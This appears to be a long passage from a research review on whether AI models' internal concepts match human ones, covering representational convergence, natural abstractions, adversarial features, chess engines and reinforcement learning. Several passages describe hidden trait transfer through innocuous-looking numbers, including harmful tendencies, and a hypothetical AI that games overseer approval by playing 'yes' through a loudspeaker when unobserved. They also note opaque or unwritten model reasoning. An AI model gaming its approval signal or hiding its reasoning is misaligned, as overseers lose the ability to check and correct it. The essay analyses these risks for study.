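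The models matched people less closely on typicality. The team tested whether a model's vector for "robin" was closer to its vector for "bird" than the vectors for less typical birds were. The correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.15 for most text-generating models, but reached 0.38 for BERT, an older and much smaller model. A model might encode typicality in some other way, so this shows only that it isn't in the most obvious place. Still, the result resembles Koepke and colleagues' finding that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

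Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. The evidence for this is weaker because their efficiency score rewards tight clusters. The algorithm that produced the models' clusters is designed to make them tight, while people didn't form categories such as "furniture" with that aim.

The same study offers some support for Carlsmith's argument, which requires a model to have concepts before developers start rewarding the corresponding behaviour. In the open model OLMo-7B, the match with human categories reached 80 per cent of its final level in the first tenth of training on text. But the study tested categories such as birds and furniture, and a concept like honesty may take longer to learn.

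### Gaps between models and the visual cortex

*Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) lists four gaps between networks and brains. One is that networks account for only about half of the variation in the activity of IT neurons, a figure that has barely moved in ten years. Mineault cites a 2025 study by Linsley, Feng and Serre in which image classifiers became worse at predicting these neurons once their classification accuracy passed about 70 per cent. He also cites a study by Gokce and Schrimpf in which more training data kept making models' behaviour more human-like, but their match with neurons levelled off.

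Networks also differ from the visual cortex in the geometry of their representations. Muzellec and Kar (2026) reversed the usual test by trying to predict a network's units from neurons. This was harder than predicting neurons from the network, which suggests that networks represent many things that the visual cortex does not.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared more than 200,000 dimensions from many networks and found a set that the networks share. Mineault describes this set as small and also shared with brains. According to Mineault, the paper's method mostly registers the dimensions along which activations vary most. A network could share those with the brain and still have many minor dimensions of its own. A high similarity score therefore doesn't rule out alien concepts, because the network may also have many features that no brain has.

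### Do models agree because people made their data?

Where models and people do agree, there are two main explanations. One, given in *Representations in vision and language converge* (2025), is that stable relationships in the external world lead both to the same concepts. The other is that models learn human concepts from data that people made.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes how human perception and interests shape this data. An ordinary camera records only light that human eyes can see, usually from about head height, and compression removes detail that people rarely notice. People also decide what is worth photographing or writing about, so a collection of photographs and a collection of text may reflect the same interests even if they have no items in common. Adding satellite images and medical scans would widen the range, but people designed the instruments that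 produce them to answer human questions.

Dragons don't exist, yet English and Portuguese word embeddings both place the word for "dragon" near the words for "serpent" and "monster". For concepts like this, the agreement between the embeddings must come from people.

Some experimental results also favour a human source for what models share. In the study by Shani and colleagues, Word2Vec and GloVe, two simple methods that predate large language models, matched human categories about as well as many modern models. Both learn only from which words appear near one another, so the broad categories must be easy to find in human text. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) tested whether people could predict where a model's feature would activate in a new image. Participants did consistently worse with models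 that had learned without human labels.

Human language can't be the whole explanation. Some of the 162 vision models learned from the same images, either with or without captions, and the dimensions of those without captions were at least as universal. Widely shared dimensions also predicted the responses of neurons in macaques, which have no human language, better than unshared ones did. But macaques have eyes much like ours, live among objects of about the same size, and were shown photographs taken by people, so the result leaves open whether a very different kind of observer would arrive at the same dimensions.

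More similarity scores won't settle whether the concepts models share are also the ones people share. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in bad light. The correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses. Similarly, a dimension that two models share might represent dogs, or the way people photograph dogs. To determine which, Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system uses the state for.

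Better evidence would come from data that people had less influence over. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* proposes training models in a simulated world whose structure researchers know, and comparing models across cultures and with other species. In a simulated world, researchers could test directly where concepts come from by creating two observers with different senses and interests, training one model on each observer's recordings, and comparing the models. The models should agree if the world determines their concepts, but if the observer does, they should agree only when the observers are alike.

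Which explanation is right may not matter for worries about today's language models. These models learn mostly from human text and images, so a shared human source is enough to give them many of our concepts. For concepts such as justice, a shared human source may even be the more reassuring explanation, because human writing gives a learner much more reason than physical regularities do to form our particular concept. But this reassurance would weaken for a system that learned mainly from its own experiments.

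### Patterns that classifiers can see and people can't

Even human-made data contains regularities that people don't notice. A change to a photograph's pixels that is too small for a person to see can make an image classifier label a dog as a cat. The same altered photograph often fools other classifiers, including ones the attacker has never used.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues explained why in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They built a strange set of training images:

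1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked another category at random, say "cat".
2. They altered the pixels slightly until a trained classifier identified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although to a person it still showed a dog.

They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. With ten categories, it got 63 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The features people could see in the training images were unrelated to the labels, so the network must have learned from the faint patterns. These patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats, or they would not have helped in the test.

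In a harder version, the team gave every image in a category the same wrong label, so that every dog, for example, was called a horse. Relying on the visible content would now give the wrong answer, but the new network still got 44 per cent right.

This is a clear case of classifiers sharing something with one another that they don't share with us. It is also a practical version of Fodor's puzzle, since the classifier's "cat" state occurs both for cats and for dogs with the right faint pattern. A system told to produce that state as often as possible could do so without any cats.

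It is less clear how widely networks share these patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that the patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by matching different views of the same image. This suggests that they are shortcuts particular to one kind of training rather than concepts that any capable system would discover.

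Mineault reports that Muzellec and Kar also tested networks trained to resist such attacks, and found that these networks' units were easier to predict from neurons in the brain than those of ordinary networks. If the resistance is the cause, some of the extra features in ordinary networks are probably fragile patterns of the kind these attacks exploit, and developers can remove at least some of them.

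### Traits passed on through meaningless numbers

Related models can also share information that others can't see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls, then had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and about 60 per cent afterwards. A model that had learned to give harmful answers also passed on that tendency through numbers, even after the team removed those with sinister associations, such as 666.

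The effect usually disappeared when the two models came from different families. The team's theoretical explanation shows why. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. One small training step to make the student imitate the teacher changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this change with the teacher's is:

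Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer. This holds whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start with different weights, the same change can have a different effect in each, so the argument no longer applies.

The numbers therefore differ from the patterns in photographs, which carry information about cats that many classifiers can use. The numbers carry information only for a model with nearly the same starting weights. They can pass on a trait that anyone would understand, such as a fondness for owls, but a developer who read the training data would find only lists of numbers.

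## Is there a theoretical reason to expect different minds to share concepts?

Nearly all the networks in these comparisons learned from data that people made, so we learn little from them about a mind that learned from very different data. A theory of where concepts come from could apply to such a mind. The best-known candidate is Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis.

### The hypothesis in three parts

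In a short statement of the idea, Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away. The hypothesis makes three claims about these summaries:

- Abstractability: they are far smaller than the things they describe.
- Human-compatibility: most human concepts are summaries of this kind.
- Convergence: a wide range of minds will end up using roughly the same ones.

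A turning gear illustrates abstractability. Nobody across the room could learn how any one of its vast number of atoms is jiggling, because the effects get lost in noise. But any small patch of the gear is enough to work out its rotation speed, from the average velocity of the atoms there and their distance from the axle.

Noise destroys most information quickly. Suppose a yes-or-no message passes along a chain, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of reversing it. After 20 steps, the message is right only 50.6 per cent of the time. Wentworth's telephone theorem concerns the limit of a very long chain, where the only information left about the start is whatever the chain conserves perfectly.

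Wentworth and Lorell (2025) cite babies' ability to learn a word from a handful of examples as evidence that people share concepts (*Natural Latents*). To learn so quickly, a baby must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. But human brains are much alike, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of mind.

*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's work by Jenner, Lang and Chan, points out that convergence depends on some less obvious claims. General-purpose minds must be able to learn any natural abstraction they come across, as a person who has never seen snow can form the concept after a few examples. Otherwise an AI might use natural abstractions that people couldn't grasp. Natural abstractions must also be roughly discrete. One mind might track a gear's speed and temperature separately, while another tracks only 0.7 times the speed plus 0.3 times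 the temperature. If every such mixture were equally useful, minds could draw on the same information and still share no concepts.

### Natural latents

To make the hypothesis precise, Wentworth and Lorell use latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain its observations without observing them directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. A latent Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

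- Mediation: once we know Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Mediation means that Λ includes everything the two parts have in common, and redundancy means that it includes nothing else.

Suppose, for example, that a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it 20 times. X₁ is the first ten flips, X₂ is the last ten, and Λ is the kind of coin. If we don't know the kind, seeing nine heads in X₁ leads us to expect many heads in X₂. Once we know the kind, X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂ any better, so mediation holds exactly.

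Redundancy holds approximately. Before any flips, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about the kind of coin. Ten flips reduce this to about 0.003 bits on average, while one flip leaves 0.47. The kind of coin is therefore very nearly a natural latent over the two batches, but not over two individual flips.

If the bias could be any number from 0 to 1, even 1,000 flips would let us estimate it only to within about 0.03. Rounding the bias would make it easier to recover from one batch, but the batches would still share the information that rounding removed.

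Some things have no natural latent. The heights of two brothers are related because they share parents and a childhood diet, but nobody could work out the parents' genes or the diet from one brother's height. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity has the same value in both parts of a system and the parts are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Every chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the details of a distant one.

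### When one model's concept translates into another's

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models of the world may contain quite different latents. They assume that:

1. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.
2. They agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.
3. Each agent's latent satisfies mediation.

They then prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

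The proof is short in the exact case. If Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it as f(X₁) or as g(X₂), and the two are always equal. Once we know Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

For the other direction, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases, then each part of the world on its own determines Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

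Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the approximate version matters more:

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left-hand side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains once we know Bob's. ε_med measures how much the two parts still depend on each other once we know Bob's latent, and ε_red is the most uncertainty that either part alone leaves about Alice's latent. In the example with two kinds of coin, any latent that fully explains the link between the batches leaves at most about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the kind of coin.

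Wentworth and Lorell work out a harder case, in which the bias could be anything and each batch has 1,000 flips. They ask which side came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so knowing the bias must leave no more than about 0.12 bits.

The theorem holds whatever kind of brain or training Bob has, so it is more general than any experiment on existing networks. But it guarantees translation in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't. If both latents are natural, translation works in both directions, because each latent is a function of the other.

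### From the theorem to actual minds

A function can exist and still be useless in practice. Jenner and colleagues had raised this problem with Wentworth's earlier results, using functions from cryptography that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stores a scrambled version of Alice's concept, his version contains all the information, but nobody can get it out. Sutter and colleagues' result about flexible translations supports the same concern, since people can find almost anything in a network if they use a complicated enough map. The theorem also puts no limit on the length of a translation, which was Wentworth's original worry.

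Another problem is that whether information is redundant depends on the choice of X₁ and X₂. Jenner and colleagues imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If we describe them by their positions, we can tell which side they are on from either position. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre and the gap between the particles. Positions of 2 and 3 give a centre of 2.5 and a gap of 1, while positions of −3 and −2 give a centre of −2.5 and the same gap. We can't tell the side from the gap alone, so this information is no longer redundant.

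Wentworth and Lorell avoid this by assuming that Alice and Bob can agree on a division, usually into parts that are separate in space or time. This seems reasonable for two agents that see objects in a room, but less clearly so for a system whose inputs are market prices or millions of simultaneous conversations.

Agreement on predictions is also a strong assumption when one agent is much more capable than the other. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, arguing that an AI with much smaller prediction errors than ours would need a very different ontology. But the theorem only requires Alice and Bob to agree about X₁ and X₂, so it could apply to a superhuman system's model of chairs even if it didn't apply to its model of chemistry.

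Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't establish that minds will use natural latents. Jenner and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had proved a theorem showing this, and Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything two parts share, so it is useful to a system with limited room to store or pass on information. It is also the largest summary that can be recovered from either part, which helps a system that can't rely on any single input. These are good reasons to expect some convergence, but we can't tell from them how much to expect. A later reviewer of the 2023 post suggested using learning theory to find out which abstractions a mind could learn with realistic amounts of data and computing power.

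The 2025 paper answers one of the 2023 criticisms. Earlier results such as the telephone theorem covered only infinitely long chains, and Jenner and colleagues objected that information about everyday concepts is lost over such chains. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy. The new theorem covers finite cases and bounds the error.

Jenner and colleagues also complained that Wentworth had run no major experiments, even though he described the hypothesis as mainly empirical. Wentworth and Lorell now cite Huh and colleagues' work as evidence that networks converge. But later tests support a narrower conclusion, and similarity scores don't test whether the shared features are natural latents.

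### An old argument about scientific concepts

In *An Ontology of Representations*, Stakenborg accepts the mathematics but questions whether the world is full of natural latents that any capable mind would find. She calls this idea convergent realism "with a change of vocabulary". Convergent realism is the view that successive scientific theories get closer to the truth about a world that exists independently of us. Its critics have long pointed to concepts that changed when theories did.

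Mass is a standard example. In Newton's physics, an object's mass is conserved, is the same for every observer, and adds up when objects are combined. No single quantity in Einstein's physics has all three properties. Relativistic mass depends on how fast the observer is moving, while rest mass doesn't add up in the ordinary way. For example, if two objects, each with a rest mass of 1 kilogram, fly towards their midpoint at 60 per cent of the speed of light, the rest mass of the pair is 2.5 kilograms.

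The translation theorem could still cover the everyday concept of mass, because the two theories make almost the same predictions at low speeds. At 300 metres per second, the same calculation differs from Newton's answer by about half a part in a trillion. The theorem offers no guarantee at speeds where the predictions differ substantially. There, a machine with the goal of maximising total mass would have to decide whether the pair counts as 2 kilograms or 2.5, much as the diamond machine had to decide about carbon-14.

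Other concepts survive a change of theory better. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalled that Yudkowsky had once seemed fairly optimistic about ontology identification because he thought ideas such as the carbon atoms in diamond are stable.

Stakenborg also challenges the example of temperature. She doubts that temperature corresponds to a single feature of nature, because a gas of molecules and a gas of light can both have a temperature although they are made of different things. This objection is weak, because a natural latent depends on how the parts of a system are related, not on what they are made of. Her point about entropy is harder to answer. To define the entropy of a classical gas, physicists have to group its possible states into cells, and the laws of motion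 don't determine how large the cells should be. As with the two particles, the summary depends partly on someone's prior choice.

Philosophers haven't settled the dispute over realism. *Small-r realism* (2026), a draft book chapter, defends something like the realist intuition but acknowledges that stating it precisely is a long-standing problem. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is a form of convergent realism, this dispute leaves it unsettled but not refuted.

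Stakenborg, too, attributes the similarities among today's networks to the human data they were trained on, and suggests that a network trained only on quantum simulations might develop concepts that don't match ours at all.

### An AI that models the world as quantum fields

In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth used a more extreme version of this idea to show what it could look like if natural abstraction failed. The example is an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Some patterns in its model are people, but it never reasons with the concept of a person. It could pass an exam without thinking about what the questions mean, by simulating the examiner as a physical system and producing whatever marks on the paper lead to a good grade. Wentworth doesn't expect a real AI to work this way.

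The translation theorem could hold even for this AI. The temperature of a gas is a function of the fields, so the AI has the information needed to compute it. But the corresponding function for "company" or "consent" would be enormously long, and the AI would have no use for it because it can simulate everything without summaries. It therefore faces no pressure to store and pass on less information. Real systems do face that pressure, which is the best theoretical reason to expect them to be less alien than this one.

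Wentworth thinks most approaches to AI safety would fail if human concepts had no usable translation. Developers couldn't reliably give an AI human values. They couldn't make it accept correction either, unless the concept of accepting correction happened to be simple enough to translate anyway. Interpretability would yield only rough correlations. An AI that cared about "humans" would care about its own version of the category, and might replace people with something that fitted it and took fewer resources. In that world, Wentworth would consider a 99 per cent chance of doom reasonable. If natural abstraction mostly holds, these approaches become possible, though they could still fail for other reasons.

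A commenter objected that such an AI could easily predict how people would answer any question about their concepts. For example, if its owners asked it to improve a company in a way they would accept, it could work out what they meant by "company" and "accept". Wentworth replied that the AI's goal would still be written in its own terms. The AI might pursue that goal very competently, but the goal might match what the owners meant only in familiar situations.

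Another commenter explained how an AI could learn a stand-in for human approval instead of the concept itself. Suppose developers train the AI by rewarding it for predicting whether a human overseer will approve of its plans. It might learn to predict the vibrations in the air where the overseer speaks. While the overseer is there, plans that produce the sound of "yes" are also plans the overseer approves of, so training can't distinguish predicting the sound from predicting approval. When the AI later acts where no overseer is present, there is no actual approval to predict, so it has to judge plans by whatever stand-in it has learned. If that stand-in is a pattern of vibrations, the AI could meet it by playing the sound of "yes" through a loudspeaker.

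One participant in the discussion doubted that this follows, because someone could always be present and the AI would get a lot of practice at reading people's opinions from the fields. But constant supervision is hard to arrange for a system that acts faster than people can check. Practice helps only if the AI learns the overseer's views rather than something that accompanies them, and training rewards both equally.

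A proxy can also fail in this way in a system with familiar concepts, as Gemma's direction for truth did during role-play. Alien concepts would make the problem worse because the right answer would be harder to find. If a network already has a short representation of what the overseer thinks, training has a fair chance of finding it. But in the quantum-field AI, almost every simple pattern that fits the training data would be something other than the overseer's opinion.

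## Do concepts stay human-like when a system outperforms people?

Even if no real system starts out like the quantum-field AI, systems might drift away from human concepts as they begin to outperform people. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes an early conjecture of Olah's about when this would happen.

On this account, very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Larger networks are harder at first, because they can't yet represent the concepts they need and rely on rough, confused versions of them. As networks improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah had found, for example, that the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. Olah expected this trend to last until networks reached about human level. After that, their concepts would still be crisp but "now quite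 alien".

In the comments, Olah confirmed Hubinger's account but softened the last part. When someone asked about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained by playing against itself, Olah guessed it had abstractions human players lacked and hoped people could grasp them with effort. Olah expected later abstractions to "take more and more effort to understand". Hubinger thought people might keep up for longer with AI assistance.

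The conjecture makes two predictions, and either could be true without the other. A system that outperforms people may gain concepts we lack, and it may lose the ones we have. The loss would be worse for anyone trying to tie a goal to a human concept, because the system must have that concept, whatever others it has.

### Human concepts in a self-taught chess player

Chess is the best-studied test. Programs have long outplayed every human, and players have names for many chess ideas. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, so any human concepts found inside it can't have come from human data.

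In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside the network. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), they trained simple probes on different layers and at different points in training to see where and when each concept became readable. The bishop pair, the advantage of still having both bishops, was clearest in the middle to late layers, very late in training. AlphaZero therefore learned this human concept by itself, and the concept became clearer as training went on.

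The same team also searched for patterns without naming them in advance. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) reports that the team found some recognisable ones, such as which squares an opponent's pieces can reach, but most of the patterns in later layers remained uninterpreted. Some of these may be alien concepts, but others may be familiar ideas that the method mixed together.

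In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) interpreted parts of a newer network, Leela Chess Zero, by substituting sparse replacements for its layers. These work much like sparse autoencoders but approximate what a layer computes. Three chess players rated the consistency of each feature's examples from 1 to 5. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, and single neurons averaged 2.05.

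The team also checked some of its labels against rules written in code. One feature seemed to mark checks that would cost the player a rook or queen. When it fired, the case fitted the rule 71.5 per cent of the time, but it fired in only 11.6 per cent of all the cases that fitted the rule. Lin and colleagues think that many features are narrower than the rules, as with the guide-dog feature that looks like a feature for dogs. They also chose which features to list, so the list doesn't show what share of the network people can understand.

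Some of the network's mistakes make sense to people too. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but Leela gave that move a probability of only 29 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for a pawn capture. The team traced this to features that exaggerated a defensive problem around one of the pawns, which is much like the explanation a chess coach might give for a student's mistake.

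Leela's network plays at about grandmaster level when it chooses moves without looking ahead. The full program is much stronger because it also searches many possible continuations. A system can therefore outperform people partly by calculating more with concepts people already have, so superhuman results don't by themselves imply that it uses concepts people lack.

### Ideas that were new to grandmasters

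Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't. The journal PNAS published the final version in 2025. The method starts from the lines of play that AlphaZero considers when it chooses a move. Let z⁺ be the network's activations along a strong line and z⁻ its activations along a weaker one. The team searched for a direction v that uses few neurons and satisfies, for as many pairs as possible:

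v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

Such a direction might represent whatever makes the strong line better, but many directions could fit by chance. The team kept only those that appeared more clearly in AlphaZero's games than in human games and that another network could learn from example positions. They then gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four improved, although the teaching failed for one concept.

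This is good evidence that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are learnable. It doesn't show how many, because the check with the other network had already removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The removed candidates may have been accidents of the search, or real concepts that are hard to teach. Four players are also a small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from practice.

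Schut and colleagues also tested for ordinary strategic concepts and could still detect them in AlphaZero's late layers with about 90 per cent accuracy. AlphaZero seems to have gained new concepts without losing the old ones, so only one of the two predictions in Olah's conjecture came true.

A concept can be new to people without being untranslatable. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test of whether someone has learned a machine's concept. Much like in Leo Gao's test for labels, the person has to predict how the machine will classify new inputs. The concept is learnable if people get good at this with a reasonable amount of teaching, and untranslatable, at least in practice, if no amount of teaching helps. The grandmasters took a less direct test because they had to find AlphaZero's move, which a strong player can sometimes do for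 a different reason.

Go shows what people can absorb over a longer period. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They found that professionals since 2016, the year AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, have kept more of these dependencies open than earlier professionals, which brings their play closer to the engines' in this respect. The rise began around 2008, though, so AlphaGo can't explain all of it.

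People can pick up such habits without understanding a program's internal concepts. In a later review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan wrote that Go players had learned a lot from the programs' moves and win-probability estimates, but he knew of no Go knowledge gained by looking inside the networks.

Some good moves may have no short explanation at all. Press and Golubev had language models propose ideas that might explain the choices of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. Each idea was a small program that returned true or false for a position, such as whether the player to move was ahead in material. They tested it on eight new positions from each of three groups:

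- positions that follow the engine's preferred move and keep the advantage, where the idea should be true;
- positions that follow a weaker move, where it should be false;
- positions that follow the preferred move and then a later mistake, where it should also be false.

An idea's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The best language model's ideas averaged 29.6 per cent, while tossing a coin for every position would average about 35 per cent. Ideas can score lower than coin tosses because many of them stay true after the later mistake. Choosing the best of up to 24 ideas with hindsight raised the average to 66 per cent, but choosing among coin-toss results in the same way would average about 60 per cent.

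These low scores don't show that Stockfish uses alien concepts, because the study didn't examine its internal workings. Stockfish examines millions of positions per second, and a slight advantage it finds may depend on exact sequences of moves that no general idea captures. The language models may also have missed ideas that a grandmaster would have found.

### Why a concept can fade in the deeper layers

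*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to fit Olah's conjecture better. The researchers trained probes to detect six human concepts in a chess network with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. The concepts included control of the centre and knight outposts, which are well-protected squares for a knight deep in enemy territory. Guessing would give about 50 per cent accuracy. The probes reached about 85 per cent in the early layers but fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15. The researchers concluded that the network thinks like people at first and drifts towards alien representations as it approaches a decision.

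But early and late layers are parts of the same player, so comparing them doesn't show what happens as a system becomes stronger. The network is also rated about 2750, roughly the level of the world's best human players, so studying it shows little about what happens beyond human ability.

The network may also have discarded the concepts by the late layers, which turn a judgement about the position into a score for a move. It could use a knight outpost to judge a move and then keep only the judgement, just as the total on a shopping bill includes the price of the milk but doesn't show it.

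The probes' design could also hide concepts. Two of the three kinds read only the activations for the last of 79 tokens, which stands for the chosen move, so they would miss anything the network stored elsewhere. The third kind reads all 79 tokens but first merges them into a weighted average, using the same weights for every board position. A knight outpost can be on many different squares, and averaging may blur it. All three are also penalised for using many weights, so they may do badly on a concept spread thinly over many neurons. Given that Schut and colleagues could read similar concepts in AlphaZero's late layers, the drop is weak evidence that stronger play requires alien concepts.

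Lomasov and colleagues then tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, so memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess became less accurate, which they took as a sign that the network had memorised patterns instead of learning the concepts. They describe the drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but the scores they list fell by only about 1 to 12 percentage points. The network also plays Chess960 much worse, at closer to an amateur's level. The probes therefore detected human concepts less accurately where the network was weaker, which fits the earlier part of Olah's curve, where weak models have confused concepts.

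### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models deal with a less familiar domain than chess, which is small and has rules that people invented. Many of these models learn to predict the energies of molecules and materials from quantum-mechanical calculations, which is close to the case that worried Stakenborg, a network trained only on quantum simulations.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models whose inputs were atomic positions, chemical formulas written as text, or protein sequences. Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately had representations more like those of the best model. For small molecules, the representations of text-based models and models using atomic positions matched more closely than those of the best-matched vision and language models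 had for pictures and captions.

Shared training data explains some of this agreement. On familiar materials, models with different designs but the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same design but different data did.

The pattern changed on inputs unlike the training data. The team took models trained mainly on materials and tested them on large, varied molecules. Nearly all of them did badly, but the overall arrangement of their representations became more alike. The models had fallen back on similar representations that left out much of the chemistry, and how closely they resembled each other now depended on their design rather than their training data. Models that recorded only the number of atoms in a molecule, for example, would match perfectly while capturing very little about it. So a high similarity score can mean that models leave out the same information,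 and this risk is greatest on unfamiliar inputs.

The study compared the models only with one another, so we don't know whether they use chemists' concepts. Researchers could test this by probing the models for concepts such as acidity, then checking whether the best models still rely on them.

### What reinforcement learning does to a language model's concepts

After a language model has learned from human text, developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results such as a correct answer to a maths problem. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model reached the answer in a human way, so this stage could plausibly make its concepts less human-like.

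Dan Shi, Zhuowen Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared the features of two small Qwen language models before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems. They also trained a copy of each model to imitate written solutions to the same problems. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score on one maths test from 26 to 77 per cent, while imitation raised it to 68 per cent.

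To compare the features, the team used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of two models from one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate direction in each model. Its share in the newly trained model is:

share = ‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

Here ‖d‖ is the sum of the absolute values in a direction. A feature that is equally large in both models has a share of 0.5. A feature with size 0.25 in the original model and 1 in the trained model has a share of 0.8, so it belongs mostly to the trained model.

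Most features had a share near 0.5 after either kind of training. Imitation produced many features with shares above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced very few. The same pattern appeared in a Llama model. In these experiments, reinforcement learning mostly changed how the models used their existing features.

The team also found 50 features in the smaller Qwen model, and 16 in the larger one, that seemed to help with questions outside maths. They tested these on questions that the original model got wrong and the trained one got right. Strengthening the features in the original models corrected between 12.5 and 56 per cent of those answers. The lower figures are unimpressive, because most of the questions have four options and random guessing would correct about a quarter. The higher figures suggest that the original model already had much of what it needed to answer correctly.

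This evidence is reassuring but limited. The share compares only the sizes of two directions, so a feature could keep a share of 0.5 even if its direction or role changed. A dictionary can also miss rare concepts. The models were small and had a modest amount of extra training, so much longer reinforcement learning could have a larger effect.

Some reasoning models have also developed odd ways of writing. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that transcripts from OpenAI's o3 model used ordinary words such as "watchers" and "vantage" in strange ways. This makes the transcripts harder to follow, but an odd word can stand for an ordinary concept, as slang often does. Researchers could check by showing people some examples and asking them to predict when the model will use the word next.

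According to the UK AI Security Institute, by late 2026 the most capable models were also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. This makes their reasoning harder to read, but it doesn't show that their concepts are less human. A person who adds two numbers silently still uses ordinary arithmetic, and so does Llama 3.1 8B when it answers questions about months. Feucht and colleagues had to study the model's activations to discover this, which is much harder than reading a transcript.

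## Are human values among the shared concepts, and how exact must the match be?

Birds, bishops and the energies of molecules all exist outside the system that represents them. Human values may be harder for a system to share, because what people value depends partly on how people are made. Yudkowsky drew this distinction in June 2024, when he replied to Wentworth's post about their disagreement. He expected an AI's overlap with human concepts to depend on what the concepts are for:

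- Predicting the natural world: he expected "noticeable alignments to human ontology" here, and said it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons.
- Acting on the world: he expected the overlap to shrink as concepts came to be about actions and what things can be used for.
- Reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the makeup of the mind that uses them: he expected much larger differences here.

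Yudkowsky counted both human values and corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, as heavily reflective. This position is much milder than his 2022 claim that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien". A commenter who compared the two statements couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind or was just writing more carefully.

### Easy for whom?

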